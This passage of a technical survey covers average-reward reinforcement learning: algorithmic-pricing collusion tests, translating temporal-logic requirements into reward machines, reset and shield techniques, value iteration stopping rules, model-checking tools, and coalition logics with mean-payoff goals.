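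Undercutting wasn't profitable in 36% of these tests. The rival cut its own price in the next period, and both firms then gradually returned to the old level. Undercutting was profitable in the other 64%, but usually only slightly, and the median gain across all tests was 0.003%. Holding the price was a small failure to optimise in the 64%, and the rival's response made it worthwhile only in the 36%. With three firms, undercutting wasn't profitable in 30% of tests.

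A single undercut followed by a full recovery leaves the long-run average unchanged. The test is still informative, because a firm could raise its average by repeating a profitable undercut whenever prices had recovered. Some undercuts can also lower prices permanently. In one simulation that Frick examined closely, the high price returned after small cuts, but after large ones both firms stayed near the competitive price.

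The study does not show that the average objective caused the restraint. Frick did not train the same algorithm with discounting, and Calvano and colleagues had already found similar punishments with discounted Q-learning, though after about a million periods. The 36% share does not prove collusion by itself, since the share was 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive. The market was also very simple, with identical firms, constant costs, predictable demand and no new competitors. Even in this market, 50,000 periods would take almost six years if each lasted an hour.

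### When the average itself changes

Each firm's surroundings change as its rival learns, and Frick notes that no general theorem guarantees convergence in this setting. A broader objection is that a changing world has no fixed average to learn. Suppose the best policy earns 1 per step for 10,000 steps and 3 per step afterwards. A thousand steps after the change, the average of all rewards is only 1.18. Differential Q-learning with shrinking step sizes also adapts more and more slowly.

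*A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of SMART, a version of R-learning for actions of varying length that divides total reward by total time so far. Another version, Relaxed-SMART, uses moving averages that give recent steps more weight. If each new reward has a weight of 1/100, the estimate in the example is almost exactly 3 after a thousand steps. But the estimate never settles, and with independent random rewards it keeps fluctuating by about 7% of their standard deviation.

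Shtossel and colleagues propose replacing the moving averages with a modified harmonic mean of the reward rates at each step. In their example, a car drives equal distances at 20 km/h and 40 km/h, so it averages 26.7 km/h rather than 30. They report better results than the two older methods in a two-state problem and in trading on real Bitcoin data. But the harmonic mean gives the car's correct average speed only because the two distances are equal. If an agent receives a reward of 1 in one hour and 10 in the next, it averages 5.5 per hour, but the harmonic mean of the two rates is 1.8. The paper defines the objective as total reward over total time, so the older ratio is correct in such cases. Any advantage of the new method must therefore come from something other than a more accurate average.

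The objection is weaker when the changes follow a pattern. If demand for deliveries rises every winter, the designer can include the season in the state, and the average over many years is well defined. A discounted learner also has to relearn its values when the world changes, although an outdated R̄ distorts every update. If changes are permanent and unpredictable, an agent can only track the recent average, using a constant step size and giving up the guarantee of convergence. Its estimate then reflects present conditions, which may be a poor guide to the average over an unending run.

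## From temporal logic to average reward: writing the objective down

Differential Q-learning can learn to maximise average reward, but a designer first has to choose the rewards. A hospital robot, for example, might have to deliver medicine, keep its battery charged and never block a fire door. The designer can easily make a mistake when turning these requirements into a number for each step. The designer can instead state the requirements in a formal language and have a program derive the rewards.

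The usual language for stating the objective is linear temporal logic (LTL). Each step of a run carries labels, such as "charging" or "door clear". A formula combines labels using "not", "or" and two operators for time, X and U. X a means that a holds at the next step, and a U b means that b holds at some step and a holds at every step before it. Two abbreviations, F ("finally") and G ("globally"), cover most everyday requirements.

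| Pattern | Formula | Example | Can a finite opening decide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | G a | The fire door is always clear | Yes, one blocked step violates it |
| Eventually | F a | The robot delivers the medicine at some point | Yes, one delivery satisfies it |
| Again and again | G F a | The robot keeps returning to its charger | No |
| From some point on | F G a | The robot ends up staying in its own ward | No |

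Every LTL formula is an omega-regular specification, meaning that a finite automaton can recognise the runs that satisfy it. LTL cannot express some omega-regular specifications, such as "the light is on at every second step, whatever happens in between". The automaton reads the labels one step at a time, and some of its transitions are marked as accepting. In the most common type, a Büchi automaton, a run satisfies the requirement if it takes accepting transitions infinitely often. For the charger, one state is enough, with an accepting transition for every step spent charging.

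Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons to prefer a formula to hand-written rewards. First, describing the desired behaviour as a whole is more natural. Second, somebody can check afterwards whether the learned policy satisfies the formula. Third, the learning algorithm has the formula from the start, whereas it gets information about rewards only by exploring, so it can use the formula's structure to learn faster.

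A formula is either true or false of a run, so a policy's score is the probability that its run satisfies the formula, and how often the agent takes accepting transitions does not matter. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares a policy that is certain to take an accepting transition every ten steps with a policy that either takes one at every step or never takes one, each with probability 1/2. The first is better because it always satisfies the formula. But if each accepting transition earned a reward of 1, the first policy would average 0.1 and the second 0.5, so an agent maximising the average would choose the worse policy.

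### The petrol station

Some requirements cannot be turned into rewards for single steps. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. The car can drive on along the road or turn into the station, from which it returns to the road. With p for a visit, the formula is (¬p) U (p ∧ X G ¬p), or "no visit until there is one, and none after that".

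Suppose a designer gives every step a reward that depends only on the state, the action and the next state, and let r be the reward for driving on. A car that visits the station exactly once then drives on forever, so its long-run average is r, the same as that of a car that never visits. If r is the best achievable average, the car that never visits is also optimal, although it violates the requirement. If another policy averages more than r, no policy that visits exactly once is optimal. For example, a bonus of 100 for each visit would make the car go back and forth between the road and the station forever. So whatever the rewards, some optimal policy violates the requirement, even if the designer knows every transition probability.

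Discounting these rewards does not help. At least one policy with the best discounted value always takes the same action on the road, so it either never visits the station or visits it again and again. With or without discounting, the reward would have to depend on whether the car has already been to the station.

A reward machine can supply this memory. It is a finite automaton that follows the run and gives rewards based on its own state and the latest step. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes LTL formulas, which state what should happen, from reward machines, which define how to reward the agent. For the car, Le and colleagues use a machine with three states, for no visits, one visit and more than one. It gives a reward of 1 for each step spent in the "one visit" state and 0 otherwise. A car that visits the station exactly once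 averages 1, whether it does so at step 10 or at step 1,000,000. A car that never visits averages 0, and so does a car that visits a second time, because it receives no reward from then on.

The rewards from any finite initial period still don't affect the long-run average. The early visit matters because the machine records it, and that record affects every later reward.

The car's position and the machine's state together form the state of a larger MDP, called the combined model. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) notes that the reward then depends only on this combined state, so standard algorithms such as Q-learning apply.

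### Every omega-regular requirement as an average

Le and colleagues prove that every omega-regular requirement has a reward machine under which any policy with the best long-run average reward also has the highest possible probability of satisfying the requirement. The designer can construct this machine without knowing the transition probabilities.

The construction is easier to follow if the designer at least knows which transitions are possible. Under any policy, almost every run of the combined model eventually stays in an end component. An end component is accepting if a run that keeps visiting all of its states satisfies the requirement. Giving the agent a reward of 1 for every step inside an accepting end component would also reward some runs that violate the requirement. Suppose a robot must keep returning to its charger, and can either wait in the corridor or go to the charger and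 back. The corridor and the charger form an accepting end component, so the robot would receive 1 per step even if it waited in the corridor forever.

The machine therefore fixes one action for each state, so that an agent that follows these actions keeps satisfying the requirement. In the corridor, this action is to go to the charger. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step as long as the agent follows the chosen actions, and 0 on every step after the agent first deviates. Each run has an average reward of 0 or 1, and a policy's expected average is never higher than its probability of satisfying the requirement. The highest achievable values of the two are equal, so a policy whose expected average is within 0.01 of the best has a probability of success within 0.01 of the highest.

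If the designer does not know which transitions are possible, the machine also keeps a list of those that have occurred and uses it to determine which actions to reward. An agent that has deviated can receive rewards again only after it discovers a new transition. The list can grow only finitely often, so the rule for giving rewards eventually stops changing.

This makes the machine very large. The car's two places and the automaton's three states give 6 combined states. With two actions and two possible next places for each, there are 24 possible transitions and about 16.8 million possible lists. If the designer knows which transitions can actually occur, the machine can be about as small as the automaton. In either case, it must read the states and actions themselves, because Alur and colleagues had shown that no such translation exists for machines that read only the labels.

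*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* claims that reward machines are less expressive than LTL because they cannot express requirements on infinite sequences. That is true of a machine that only recognises finite patterns, but taking the long-run average of its rewards gives an objective over infinite sequences.

Le and colleagues also show how an agent can learn an optimal policy by solving a series of discounted problems. In the kth problem, the discount factor is 1 − 1/k, the permitted error is 1/k, and the learning algorithm may fail with probability 1/k². These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many attempts fail. Eventually, the discount factor exceeds the Blackwell threshold and the permitted error is small enough to rule out any suboptimal policy. From some attempt onwards, every policy the agent learns is therefore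 optimal. However, nobody can tell when that has happened, and no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy within a known time.

### Why discounting cannot do the same

A translation into discounted reward must fix the rewards and the discount factor before anyone knows the transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues prove that no such translation into discounted reward machines works for every LTL formula. An example adapted from Le and colleagues shows why.

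A robot must collect samples again and again. It can enter a laboratory, where it collects one at every step, or wait at a counter in case samples arrive. Suppose first that the laboratory door is safe and that no sample ever arrives at the counter. Waiting forever then violates the requirement, so any correct translation of the requirement into discounted rewards must give waiting forever a lower value than the best achievable.

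Now suppose the laboratory door leads to a locked storeroom one time in a million, and at each step a sample arrives at the counter with probability one in a million. Waiting at the counter is now the only way to satisfy the requirement with probability 1. But the discounted values have hardly changed. With γ = 0.99, the steps after the first sample arrives at the counter together carry about 0.01% of the total weight on average. For any fixed rewards and discount factor, waiting still has a lower value than the best policy if both chances are small enough, so the translation fails.

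The long-run average can handle this case because the first sample can change the reward for the whole of the remaining run, however late it arrives. The machine of Le and colleagues gives a reward of 0 at the counter until the first sample arrives and 1 per step afterwards. Waiting therefore gives a long-run average of 1 with probability 1, while the laboratory gives an expected average of 0.999999. The machine's memory is essential here too. Le and colleagues use a version of this example to show that rewards for single steps can fail even when the requirement is prefix-independent.

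Earlier methods used discounted reward with an extra parameter. Hahn and colleagues add a final "success" state to the combined model. Each accepting transition leads there with probability 1 − ζ, so an agent that keeps taking accepting transitions arrives with probability 1. They prove that maximising the chance of arriving gives the right policy if ζ is close enough to 1, but how close it must be depends on the MDP. In one test, the agent had to choose between two routes. One had many accepting transitions but ended badly, and the other had accepting transitions only at the end. At low values of ζ, the agent rated the routes as equal and satisfied the requirement with probability 0.5, and it picked the right route only at high values.

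Alur and colleagues prove that no translation of "always" or "eventually" requirements into discounted reward, even one that alters the MDP, guarantees that a policy nearly optimal for the reward is also nearly optimal for the requirement.

### Requirements that allow a fresh start

Although the car can always drive back to the road, it can't undo a second visit to the petrol station, so the combined model can contain traps even when the MDP itself is communicating. This is a serious problem for an agent that has to learn from one unbroken run, because the convergence proof for Differential Q-learning assumes a communicating MDP.

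Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, avoid the problem by restricting the requirements to absolute liveness specifications. A requirement is of this kind if at least one run satisfies it and every run that satisfies it still does so after any finite sequence of steps is added at the start. In LTL, this means that the formula φ is equivalent to F φ. "Eventually", "again and again" and "from some point on" all qualify. "Always" does not, because a run that always keeps the fire door clear would no longer do so if the added steps included the robot blocking it.

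Absolute liveness is stronger than the condition that the agent can always still succeed. "The robot starts at its charger or visits the kitchen later" meets only the weaker condition. The robot can still visit the kitchen after any opening, but a run that starts at the charger and never reaches the kitchen violates the requirement once a step elsewhere is added at the beginning. Absolute liveness is weaker than prefix independence, which also requires that removing an opening never changes whether a run satisfies the requirement. "Eventually deliver" is absolutely live but not prefix independent, because if a robot delivers medicine only once, removing the steps up to and including the delivery leaves a run that violates it.

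In a communicating MDP, the best achievable probability of satisfying such a requirement is either 0 or 1. If it is positive, the agent has some chance q of getting from the starting state into an accepting end component within a fixed number of steps. If an attempt fails, the agent can return to the starting state and try again, because a failed attempt does not prevent it from satisfying the requirement later. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − q)^k, which for q = 1/10 is about 0.5% after 50 attempts. A safety rule does not allow second attempts, so if the robot's first move blocks the fire door with probability 1/10, the robot can satisfy the rule with probability at most 0.9.

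This also removes the difficulty that Hahn and colleagues described. When success is possible, the agent never has to choose between a certain success with few accepting transitions and an uncertain one with many. If the combined model were communicating, one could then give a reward of 1 for each accepting transition.

### Resetting the automaton

Even for an absolute liveness specification, the automaton can get stuck. For example, a specification might require a lamp to eventually either stay on forever or stay off forever. The automaton has one state for each alternative. The agent decides when to enter one of them and cannot switch to the other afterwards.

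Kazemi and colleagues therefore give the agent an extra action that returns the automaton to its starting state but leaves the robot where it is. The agent receives a reward of 1 for an accepting transition, a negative reward c for a reset, and 0 for every other transition. The reset action makes the combined model communicating, which means that the agent can get from any combined state to any other. To do so, it goes to the starting state of the MDP, resets the automaton and follows a path from there to its target.

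The reset reward c must be negative enough to deter repeated resets. Suppose a robot must eventually stay indoors for good and keep charging. A slow charger indoors gives it one accepting transition every ten steps, for an average of 0.1. It can also use a charger on the porch, which counts as indoors, for three steps in a row, but must then go outside for a step. If it resets the automaton each time, this five-step cycle earns 3 + c. With c = −1, the average is 0.4, and the robot keeps going outside forever. With c below −2.5, it stays indoors.

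In general, a penalty above 1/p is large enough, where p is the smallest share of steps spent on resets among policies that keep resetting and always take the same action in a given combined state. A designer who does not know the transition probabilities knows neither p nor the Blackwell threshold for the discount factor. The convergence theorem therefore guarantees success only "for a suitable value of c".

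The guarantee covers policies that fix one action for each combined state. An agent with unlimited memory could exploit the average. If its task is to eventually stay in one room for good, it could stay for one step, then two, then three, and so on, leaving and resetting after each stay. The interruptions become so rare that its average reward is still 1, but it never stays in the room for good.

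The method also works in weakly communicating MDPs, provided that the requirement still holds after one removes a finite opening.

### A second reward

A requirement such as "keep returning to the charger" does not specify what the robot should do the rest of the time. Kazemi and colleagues therefore also consider agents that must maximise a second average reward using only the policies most likely to satisfy the requirement.

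Sometimes no policy with finite memory achieves this, for the same reason as in the earlier example of an agent that must keep giving up reward to visit a certain state. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step at its workplace and must keep returning to its charger. If it works for k steps between visits and each visit takes two steps without reward, it averages k/(k + 2), so it can reach the best average of 1 only by making its visits rarer and rarer.

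The method uses random inspections to get arbitrarily close to the best average. In normal operation, the agent earns the second reward, and at each step an inspection starts with a small probability β. During an inspection, the agent earns less at every step than the worst normal reward until it takes an accepting transition. With β = 1/100, an inspection starts after about 100 steps of normal operation on average, so the robot in the example would average about 0.98. The agent can again reset the automaton for a large penalty, and it can also end an inspection early for a large penalty.

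Kazemi and colleagues prove that a small enough β and a large enough penalty keep the agent's average within any chosen distance of the best average, while the agent still satisfies the requirement with the highest possible probability. If β then shrinks towards 0 as the agent follows the learned policy, the agent reaches the best average. This again takes unlimited memory, because the agent has to keep track of an ever smaller β.

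### Experiments without resets

Kazemi and colleagues compared their method, which used Differential Q-learning, with the method of Hahn and colleagues and one by Bozkurt and colleagues, whose discount factor depends on the state. Both earlier methods used ordinary Q-learning. In the first experiment, the agents learned from one continuous run, without resets to a starting state. Because good settings for the earlier methods might not exist, Kazemi and colleagues drew 200 random combinations of settings for each method and example instead of tuning those methods by hand. They trained an agent for 10 million steps with each combination.

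On many of the examples, none of the 200 combinations let the earlier methods learn a policy that satisfied the requirement. Their combined models may not be communicating, so an agent can get stuck in states where it learns nothing more. With the new method, at least one combination reached probability 1 of satisfying the requirement on every example, though a designer would still have to find such a combination.

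In the second experiment, Kazemi and colleagues allowed the earlier methods regular resets to a starting state but still gave the new method none. They tuned all the settings by hand for speed. They then used a model checker, a program that calculates exact probabilities from a complete model, to confirm that the resulting policies were optimal. The table gives the training times in seconds, averaged over five runs.

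| Example | Combined states | Kazemi and colleagues, no resets | Hahn and colleagues, with resets | Bozkurt and colleagues, with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adverse | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| frozenLarge | 256 | 4.07 | 3.88 | 8.79 |
| windy | 366 | 1.40 | 1.81 | 2.61 |
| windyStoch | 390 | 2.97 | 3.91 | 2.53 |
| grid5x5 | 100 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
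| ishift | 29 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC2 | 288 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

The new method was the fastest on three examples and tied for fastest on one. It was slower on the two largest, taking about five times as long as the fastest method on one and nearly three times as long on the other, so resets remain useful where they are available. A reset penalty of 1 was enough in eight cases, but doublegrid used 2 and adverse used 150. A designer could not tune the penalty this way in an unknown environment, because the model checker needs the complete model.

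Kazemi and colleagues also tested seven examples that had a second reward and between 8 and 896 combined states. In all seven, the agents learned to satisfy the requirement with probability 1, in 0.8 to 2.0 seconds. One agent averaged a reward of 0.999, where the best possible was 1. In the other six examples the best possible average was 0, and one agent averaged −0.1 while the rest came within 0.004 of 0. Kazemi and colleagues used only problems small enough for a table of values, and left neural networks to future work.

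### When "never" becomes "stop at some point"

Any requirement φ that some run satisfies can be turned into an absolute liveness specification by replacing it with F φ, "eventually φ holds from then on". Kazemi and colleagues mention this as a reason their method applies widely. Requirements that something happen "again and again" or hold "from some point on" do not change. But "the fire door is always clear" becomes "from some point on, the fire door is always clear". This permits any finite number of violations, so a robot can block the door for a million steps and still satisfy it. Similarly, "visit the petrol station exactly once" becomes "visit it at least once, but only finitely often".

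A long-run average can express the strict rule if a reward machine gives a reward of 1 per step until the first violation and 0 forever after. The expected average is then the probability that the agent never breaks the rule. But after one violation, every policy averages 0, so the agent has no reason to avoid a second. And if every action has at least a one-in-a-million chance of violating the rule, the agent will eventually break it with probability 1, so careful and reckless policies all score 0. The average number of violations per step distinguishes careful policies from reckless ones and gives the agent a reason to avoid further violations, but it ignores any finite number of violations.

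A designer may therefore want to enforce the strict rule separately. One option is to make it a constraint on the learning problem, but the theory of learning under such constraints is still incomplete. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025), for example, leaves omega-regular requirements and multiple constraints to future work.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes another option, called a shield. A program builds the shield from a safety rule in temporal logic and a simplified model of the environment. The shield blocks any action that would violate the rule, including during training. It does not depend on the agent's rewards or learning algorithm, so the agent can maximise a long-run average using the remaining actions. In most of the paper's experiments, the shield also improved learning. Its main drawback is that somebody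 must supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when, which the paper argues is unavoidable when safety depends on the state of the environment. If that model is wrong, the shield may allow unsafe actions.

Many requirements split naturally into a part that a shield enforces and a part that the agent learns by maximising an average. Hahn and colleagues give the typical example (F G goal) ∧ (G ¬trap), which means that the agent should eventually stay at its goal and never enter a trap. A shield can enforce the second part while the agent learns the first. "Visit the petrol station exactly once" likewise splits into "at most once", which the shield enforces, and "at least once", which the agent learns.

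The division can bring back the problem that resetting the automaton solved. Once the car has visited the station, the shield blocks the entrance, and the car can never return to a state in which a visit is allowed. The model with the shield is therefore no longer communicating, so the convergence guarantee for learning from one unbroken run does not apply. This is harmless here because the car has already done what it had to do. But if a shield blocked the only corridor to the charger after the robot's first visit, no amount of learning would let the robot keep returning to it.

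## Checking a long-run average: by model and by test

A designer who has a complete model of a system can calculate its best long-run average without running it, much as Kazemi and colleagues used a model checker to confirm what their agents had learned. If the designer can only observe the system running, they have to infer its long-run behaviour from a finite record, which requires extra assumptions.

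### End components first, then the way to reach them

In a finite MDP, almost every run eventually settles in a maximal end component. Ashok, Chatterjee and colleagues (2017), in *Value Iteration for Long-run Average Reward in Markov Decision Processes*, therefore write the best expected average from a given state as

maximum over policies of [sum over maximal end components M of (probability of settling in M) × (best average within M)].

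A program can find the components, compute the best average in each, and then look for the best way to reach them.

To find the components, the algorithm groups states that can all reach one another, deletes every action that might lead out of its group, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. This takes polynomial time. For the pump with the overdrive action, the algorithm deletes overdrive because it may wreck the pump. This leaves two components, whose best averages are 2.6 and 0.

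All states in a component have the same best average, so Ashok and colleagues replace each component with a single state. From that state, the agent can either leave by one of the deleted actions or "stay" permanently and receive the component's average.

Suppose action A leads with equal chance to a component with an average of 3 or one with an average of 0, and action B always leads to a component with an average of 1. The expected average is 1.5 for A and 1 for B, so A is better. Ashok and colleagues convert the expected average into a single probability of winning, which existing tools handle well. Staying in a component leads to a win with probability equal to its average divided by the highest reward, here 3. A then wins with probability 1/2 and B with probability 1/3, and multiplying these by 3 recovers the expected averages.

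The answer changes if the designer requires an average of at least 1 with probability at least 0.9. The program then has to maximise the chance of settling in a component whose best average is at least 1. That chance is 0.5 for A and 1 for B, so only B passes. An agent that picks A with probability 0.2 and B otherwise has a chance of exactly 0.9, so it also passes, and its expected average is 1.1.

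Latha and colleagues also consider conditional value-at-risk, the expected result in a chosen share of the worst runs. In the worst tenth of runs, A averages 0 and B averages 1, so B is better by this measure. The two score the same only when the chosen share is three quarters.

### Linear programming over time shares

Linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear conditions, can compute the best average within a component. Each variable is the share of steps on which the agent is in a given state and takes a given action. The shares must add up to 1, and the agent must enter each state as often as it leaves it.

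For the pump, let g be the share of steps spent running a good pump, u the share spent running a worn one, and w the share spent on repairs. The program is

maximise 4g + u − 3w, with g + u + w = 1, g = ¾g + w, and no share below 0.

The second condition gives w = g/4, so u = 1 − 1.25g and the average reward is 1 + 2g. Because u cannot be negative, g is at most 0.8, and the best average reward is 2.6. At that point u = 0, which means the operator always repairs a worn pump.

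When a model has several components, the program needs further variables for the steps the agent takes before it settles in one. The full program's size is proportional to the number of transitions, and it can be solved in polynomial time, but Ashok and colleagues call it "quite involved" and find it slow to solve in practice for large models.

With this method, the designer can often add a requirement with just one more condition. If repairs may take up at most 10% of steps, the designer adds w ≤ 0.1. Then g is at most 0.4, and the best average falls to 1.8. The operator reaches this average by repairing a worn pump with probability 1/6 at each step.

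### Value iteration and when to stop

Value iteration starts with a total of 0 in every state. In each round, it computes the best total for one more step from the totals of the previous round:

new total of s = maximum over actions a of [r(s, a) + sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × old total of s′].

After n rounds, the total is the most an agent can expect to earn in n steps. The table shows the first five rounds for the pump and the gain, which is how much each total rose in that round.

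| Round | Total, good | Total, worn | Gain, good | Gain, worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 7.25 | 2 | 3.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 9.94 | 4.25 | 2.69 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 12.52 | 6.94 | 2.58 | 2.69 |
| 5 | 15.12 | 9.52 | 2.61 | 2.58 |

The total divided by n approaches the best average slowly. After five rounds, it is 3.02 for a good pump and 1.90 for a worn one. The gains, which are the amounts one more step adds to the total from each starting state, are much more accurate. In a communicating MDP, the best average always lies between the smallest and largest gain, here 2.58 and 2.61. If one more step adds nearly the same amount wherever the agent starts, no policy can average much more than that per step.

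For a single component, it is therefore valid to stop when the largest and smallest gains differ by less than the permitted error. In some models the gains cycle instead of converging. Adding a chance of staying put to every state, and adjusting the rewards to match, prevents the cycling without changing the average.

The rule does not work for a whole model with several components. If one component averages 3 and another 0, their gains never converge to the same value. Puterman conjectured in his 1994 textbook on MDPs that one could instead stop when the difference between the largest and smallest gains stops shrinking. Ashok and colleagues refuted this with a two-state model.

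In a version of their example, an agent in room 1 can stay and earn 90 per step, or use a step to move to room 2 and earn nothing for that step. In room 2 it can earn 100 per step or go back. The best average is 100 from either room. In both rounds 1 and 2, the gains are 90 for room 1 and 100 for room 2. The conjectured rule stops because the gains haven't changed, and it gives an answer of 90 for room 1. The valid rule would continue because the two rooms' gains still differ by 10. The gains first change in round 11, when the extra reward from room 2 outweighs the step lost in moving. If the move also carried a penalty of 1,000, they would not change until round 111.

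The mistake resembles choosing a finite horizon. Two rounds of value iteration find the best plan for two steps, which is to stay in room 1. The error also occurred on two of the models that Ashok and colleagues tested. The conjectured rule stopped after 4 and 10 seconds, but the values were still wrong after the same calculation had run for an hour.

### Bounds from above and below

They fix this by applying the valid rule separately in each component, allowing half of the permitted error there and half in calculating how to reach the components.

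The second calculation also needs a lower and an upper bound, because a value that has stopped changing may still be far from correct. Suppose two rooms have doors to each other, and the only other way out leads to success with probability 0.3. The lower bound for each room starts at 0 and rises to 0.3. The upper bound starts at 1 and stays there, because each room leads to the other, whose upper bound is still 1. If the program merges the two rooms into one state, only the way out remains, and the upper bound falls to 0.3.

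Ashok and colleagues also give a version that computes bounds only where they matter. Suppose the agent can reach a component with probability at most 0.001, and rewards never exceed 20. The component then adds at most 0.02 to the result, so if the permitted error is 0.1, the program can skip it. If the agent can choose between a component with a long-run average of at most 4.4 and one with an average of at least 4.5, the program can stop refining the bounds for the worse one. The program finds the components to examine by simulating runs that always take the action with the highest upper bound. A user can interrupt it at any time and still get valid bounds.

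With a time limit of one hour and a permitted error of 10⁻⁶, the linear-programming tool MultiGain did not finish on models with 93,068 and 668,836 states. Value iteration by component solved them in 70 and 820 seconds. It ran out of memory on a three-million-state model of a network protocol, but the version that examines only the relevant states finished in 5 seconds after visiting 481 states. That version timed out on three models that each had a single component, one of them with only 809 states.

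### What the tools support

By 2023, several programs could compute long-run averages. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared three of them on 20 MDPs, on a computer with 8 GB of memory: Storm, a general-purpose model checker; MultiGain 2.0, which uses linear programming; and PET, which uses value iteration on the part of the model it has explored. Storm was the fastest on 19 of the 20 MDPs. The table gives times in seconds for six of them.

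| Model | States | Storm | MultiGain 2.0 | PET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zeroconf | 1,088 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 1.79 |
| investor | 6,688 | 0.07 | 4.19 | 5.15 |
| consensus | 104,576 | 4.83 | 189.95 | 4,505.29 |
| mer | 119,305 | 41.82 | 2,385.99 | 41.52 |
| eajs | 193,728 | 0.71 | 36.61 | 345.28 |
| wlan | 284,446 | 1.26 | 9.04 | 24.82 |

The number of states in a model poorly predicts how long checking it takes. Storm took over 30 times as long on "mer" as on "wlan", even though "wlan" has more than twice as many states.

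The tools also differ in the precision they guarantee. Storm can return either an exact fraction or an answer within a chosen error, and MultiGain's answers are exact apart from rounding. PRISM-games and Tempest, which handle games with an opponent, gave no guarantee of precision. The comparison lists PRISM, a widely used model checker, for temporal logic, and its extensions MultiGain and PRISM-games for long-run averages. Storm was the only tool that accepted negative rewards directly. To check the pump with the others, a user has to add 3 to every reward and subtract 3 from the answer.

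### Several objectives at once

A designer with several objectives may want to know which combinations of values a single policy can achieve. The best trade-offs, where no objective can improve without another getting worse, make up the Pareto front. Quatmann and Katoen's method approximates this front from both sides by repeatedly maximising a weighted sum of the objectives. Each maximisation finds one combination that some policy achieves and rules out every combination with a higher weighted sum.

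In their model, one policy averages 4 with an expected loss of 2, and another averages 3 with no loss. Maximising the average alone finds the first policy and rules out any average above 4. Minimising the loss alone finds the second. A third search gives the average twice the weight of the loss. Both policies then score 6, because 2 × 4 − 2 = 2 × 3 − 0, and no policy scores more. No policy can therefore achieve a combination of average and loss beyond the straight line between these two. An agent can reach every point on the line by choosing between the two policies at random, so no further searches are needed.

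In the 2023 comparison, Storm could combine long-run averages with total rewards and probabilities of reaching a state, and approximate the front for any number of objectives. MultiGain combined long-run averages with temporal-logic requirements and computed fronts for up to three objectives.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

All these calculations take the transition probabilities as given. If the probabilities are estimates from data, it is safer to allow a range for each and calculate the average the agent can guarantee if an adversary picks the worst values.

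If a good pump wears out with probability p, an operator who always repairs it averages (4 − 3p)/(1 + p). This average falls as p rises, from 2.6 at p = 0.25 to 1.67 at p = 0.5, so an operator who knows only that p is at most 0.5 can guarantee an expected average of at least 1.67. Never repairing averages 1, so always repairing is better as long as the upper limit for p is below 0.75.

Latha and colleagues show that when the agent can see the full state, deciding whether it can guarantee a given expected average is in NP ∩ coNP. The problem is then as hard as solving a class of games with no known polynomial-time algorithm. When the agent sees the state only partially, the problem is undecidable, so no program can answer it correctly in every case.

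### Coalitions that need a temporal goal and an average

Other agents can also prevent a group from reaching its target long-run average. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) introduces the logic ATL*mp for such cases. ATL*mp extends ATL*, a logic whose formulas state that a coalition can satisfy a temporal-logic requirement whatever the other agents do. Formulas in ATL*mp can also include minimum long-run averages, and the coalition must achieve both with the same strategy.

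In Najib's example, two robots must work together to carry large pallets from a left or a right loading bay, each of which supplies its own production line. A delivery earns 4 for its line. If other traffic blocks the aisle, both lines lose 1, but the aisle is then clear for the next attempt. Suppose the traffic blocks the aisle whenever it can. If the robots alternate between the bays, every six steps include one delivery for each line and two delays. Each line therefore gets 4 − 2 = 2, an average of 1/3 per step, and no strategy can guarantee both lines more than that.

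The example also shows why two separate checks are not enough. The robots can guarantee the left line an average of 1 by serving only that line, which earns 4 − 1 = 3 every three steps. They can also guarantee that they never serve the same bay twice in a row. But they can't guarantee both at once, because alternating gives the left line only 1/3 when the traffic keeps blocking.

Suppose the robots must instead serve both bays again and again while the left line averages 1. They need unlimited memory to average exactly 1, like the robot that had to keep returning to its charger, but with finite memory they can get as close as they like. To guarantee 0.99, they can make 133 deliveries from the left bay for each one from the right. For 0.999, they need 1,333 left deliveries for each right one. Najib proves that the memory an agent needs can grow in proportion to the denominator of the threshold,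 even when the game and the temporal requirement stay the same.

Checking an ATL*mp formula with one kind of reward is 2EXPTIME-complete. In the worst case, the computing time grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for an input of size n, and no algorithm can avoid such growth. Checking ATL* without averages is in the same class, so by this measure the average adds no difficulty. The difficulty comes from the temporal formula, which can require a huge automaton, and Najib finds lower complexity for restricted kinds of formula. With several kinds of reward, the result still holds for strategies with finite memory, but the problem is open for strategies with unlimited memory.

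A coalition strategy has to work against every possible behaviour of the other players. Another approach is to assume that those players pursue goals of their own. In *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022) ask whether a game in which each player maximises a long-run average has a Nash equilibrium whose run satisfies a temporal requirement. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. For the two firms in Frick's pricing simulation, the question could be whether some equilibrium keeps prices high forever. Even if one does, the firms might settle on a different equilibrium.

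| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| What is the best average in a known MDP? | polynomial time |
| Can an agent guarantee an average if an adversary picks the probabilities? | in NP ∩ coNP |
| Can it do so without seeing the full state? | undecidable |
| Can a coalition enforce several averages, with no temporal goal? | coNP-complete |
| Can it enforce one average and an LTL goal together? | 2EXPTIME-complete |
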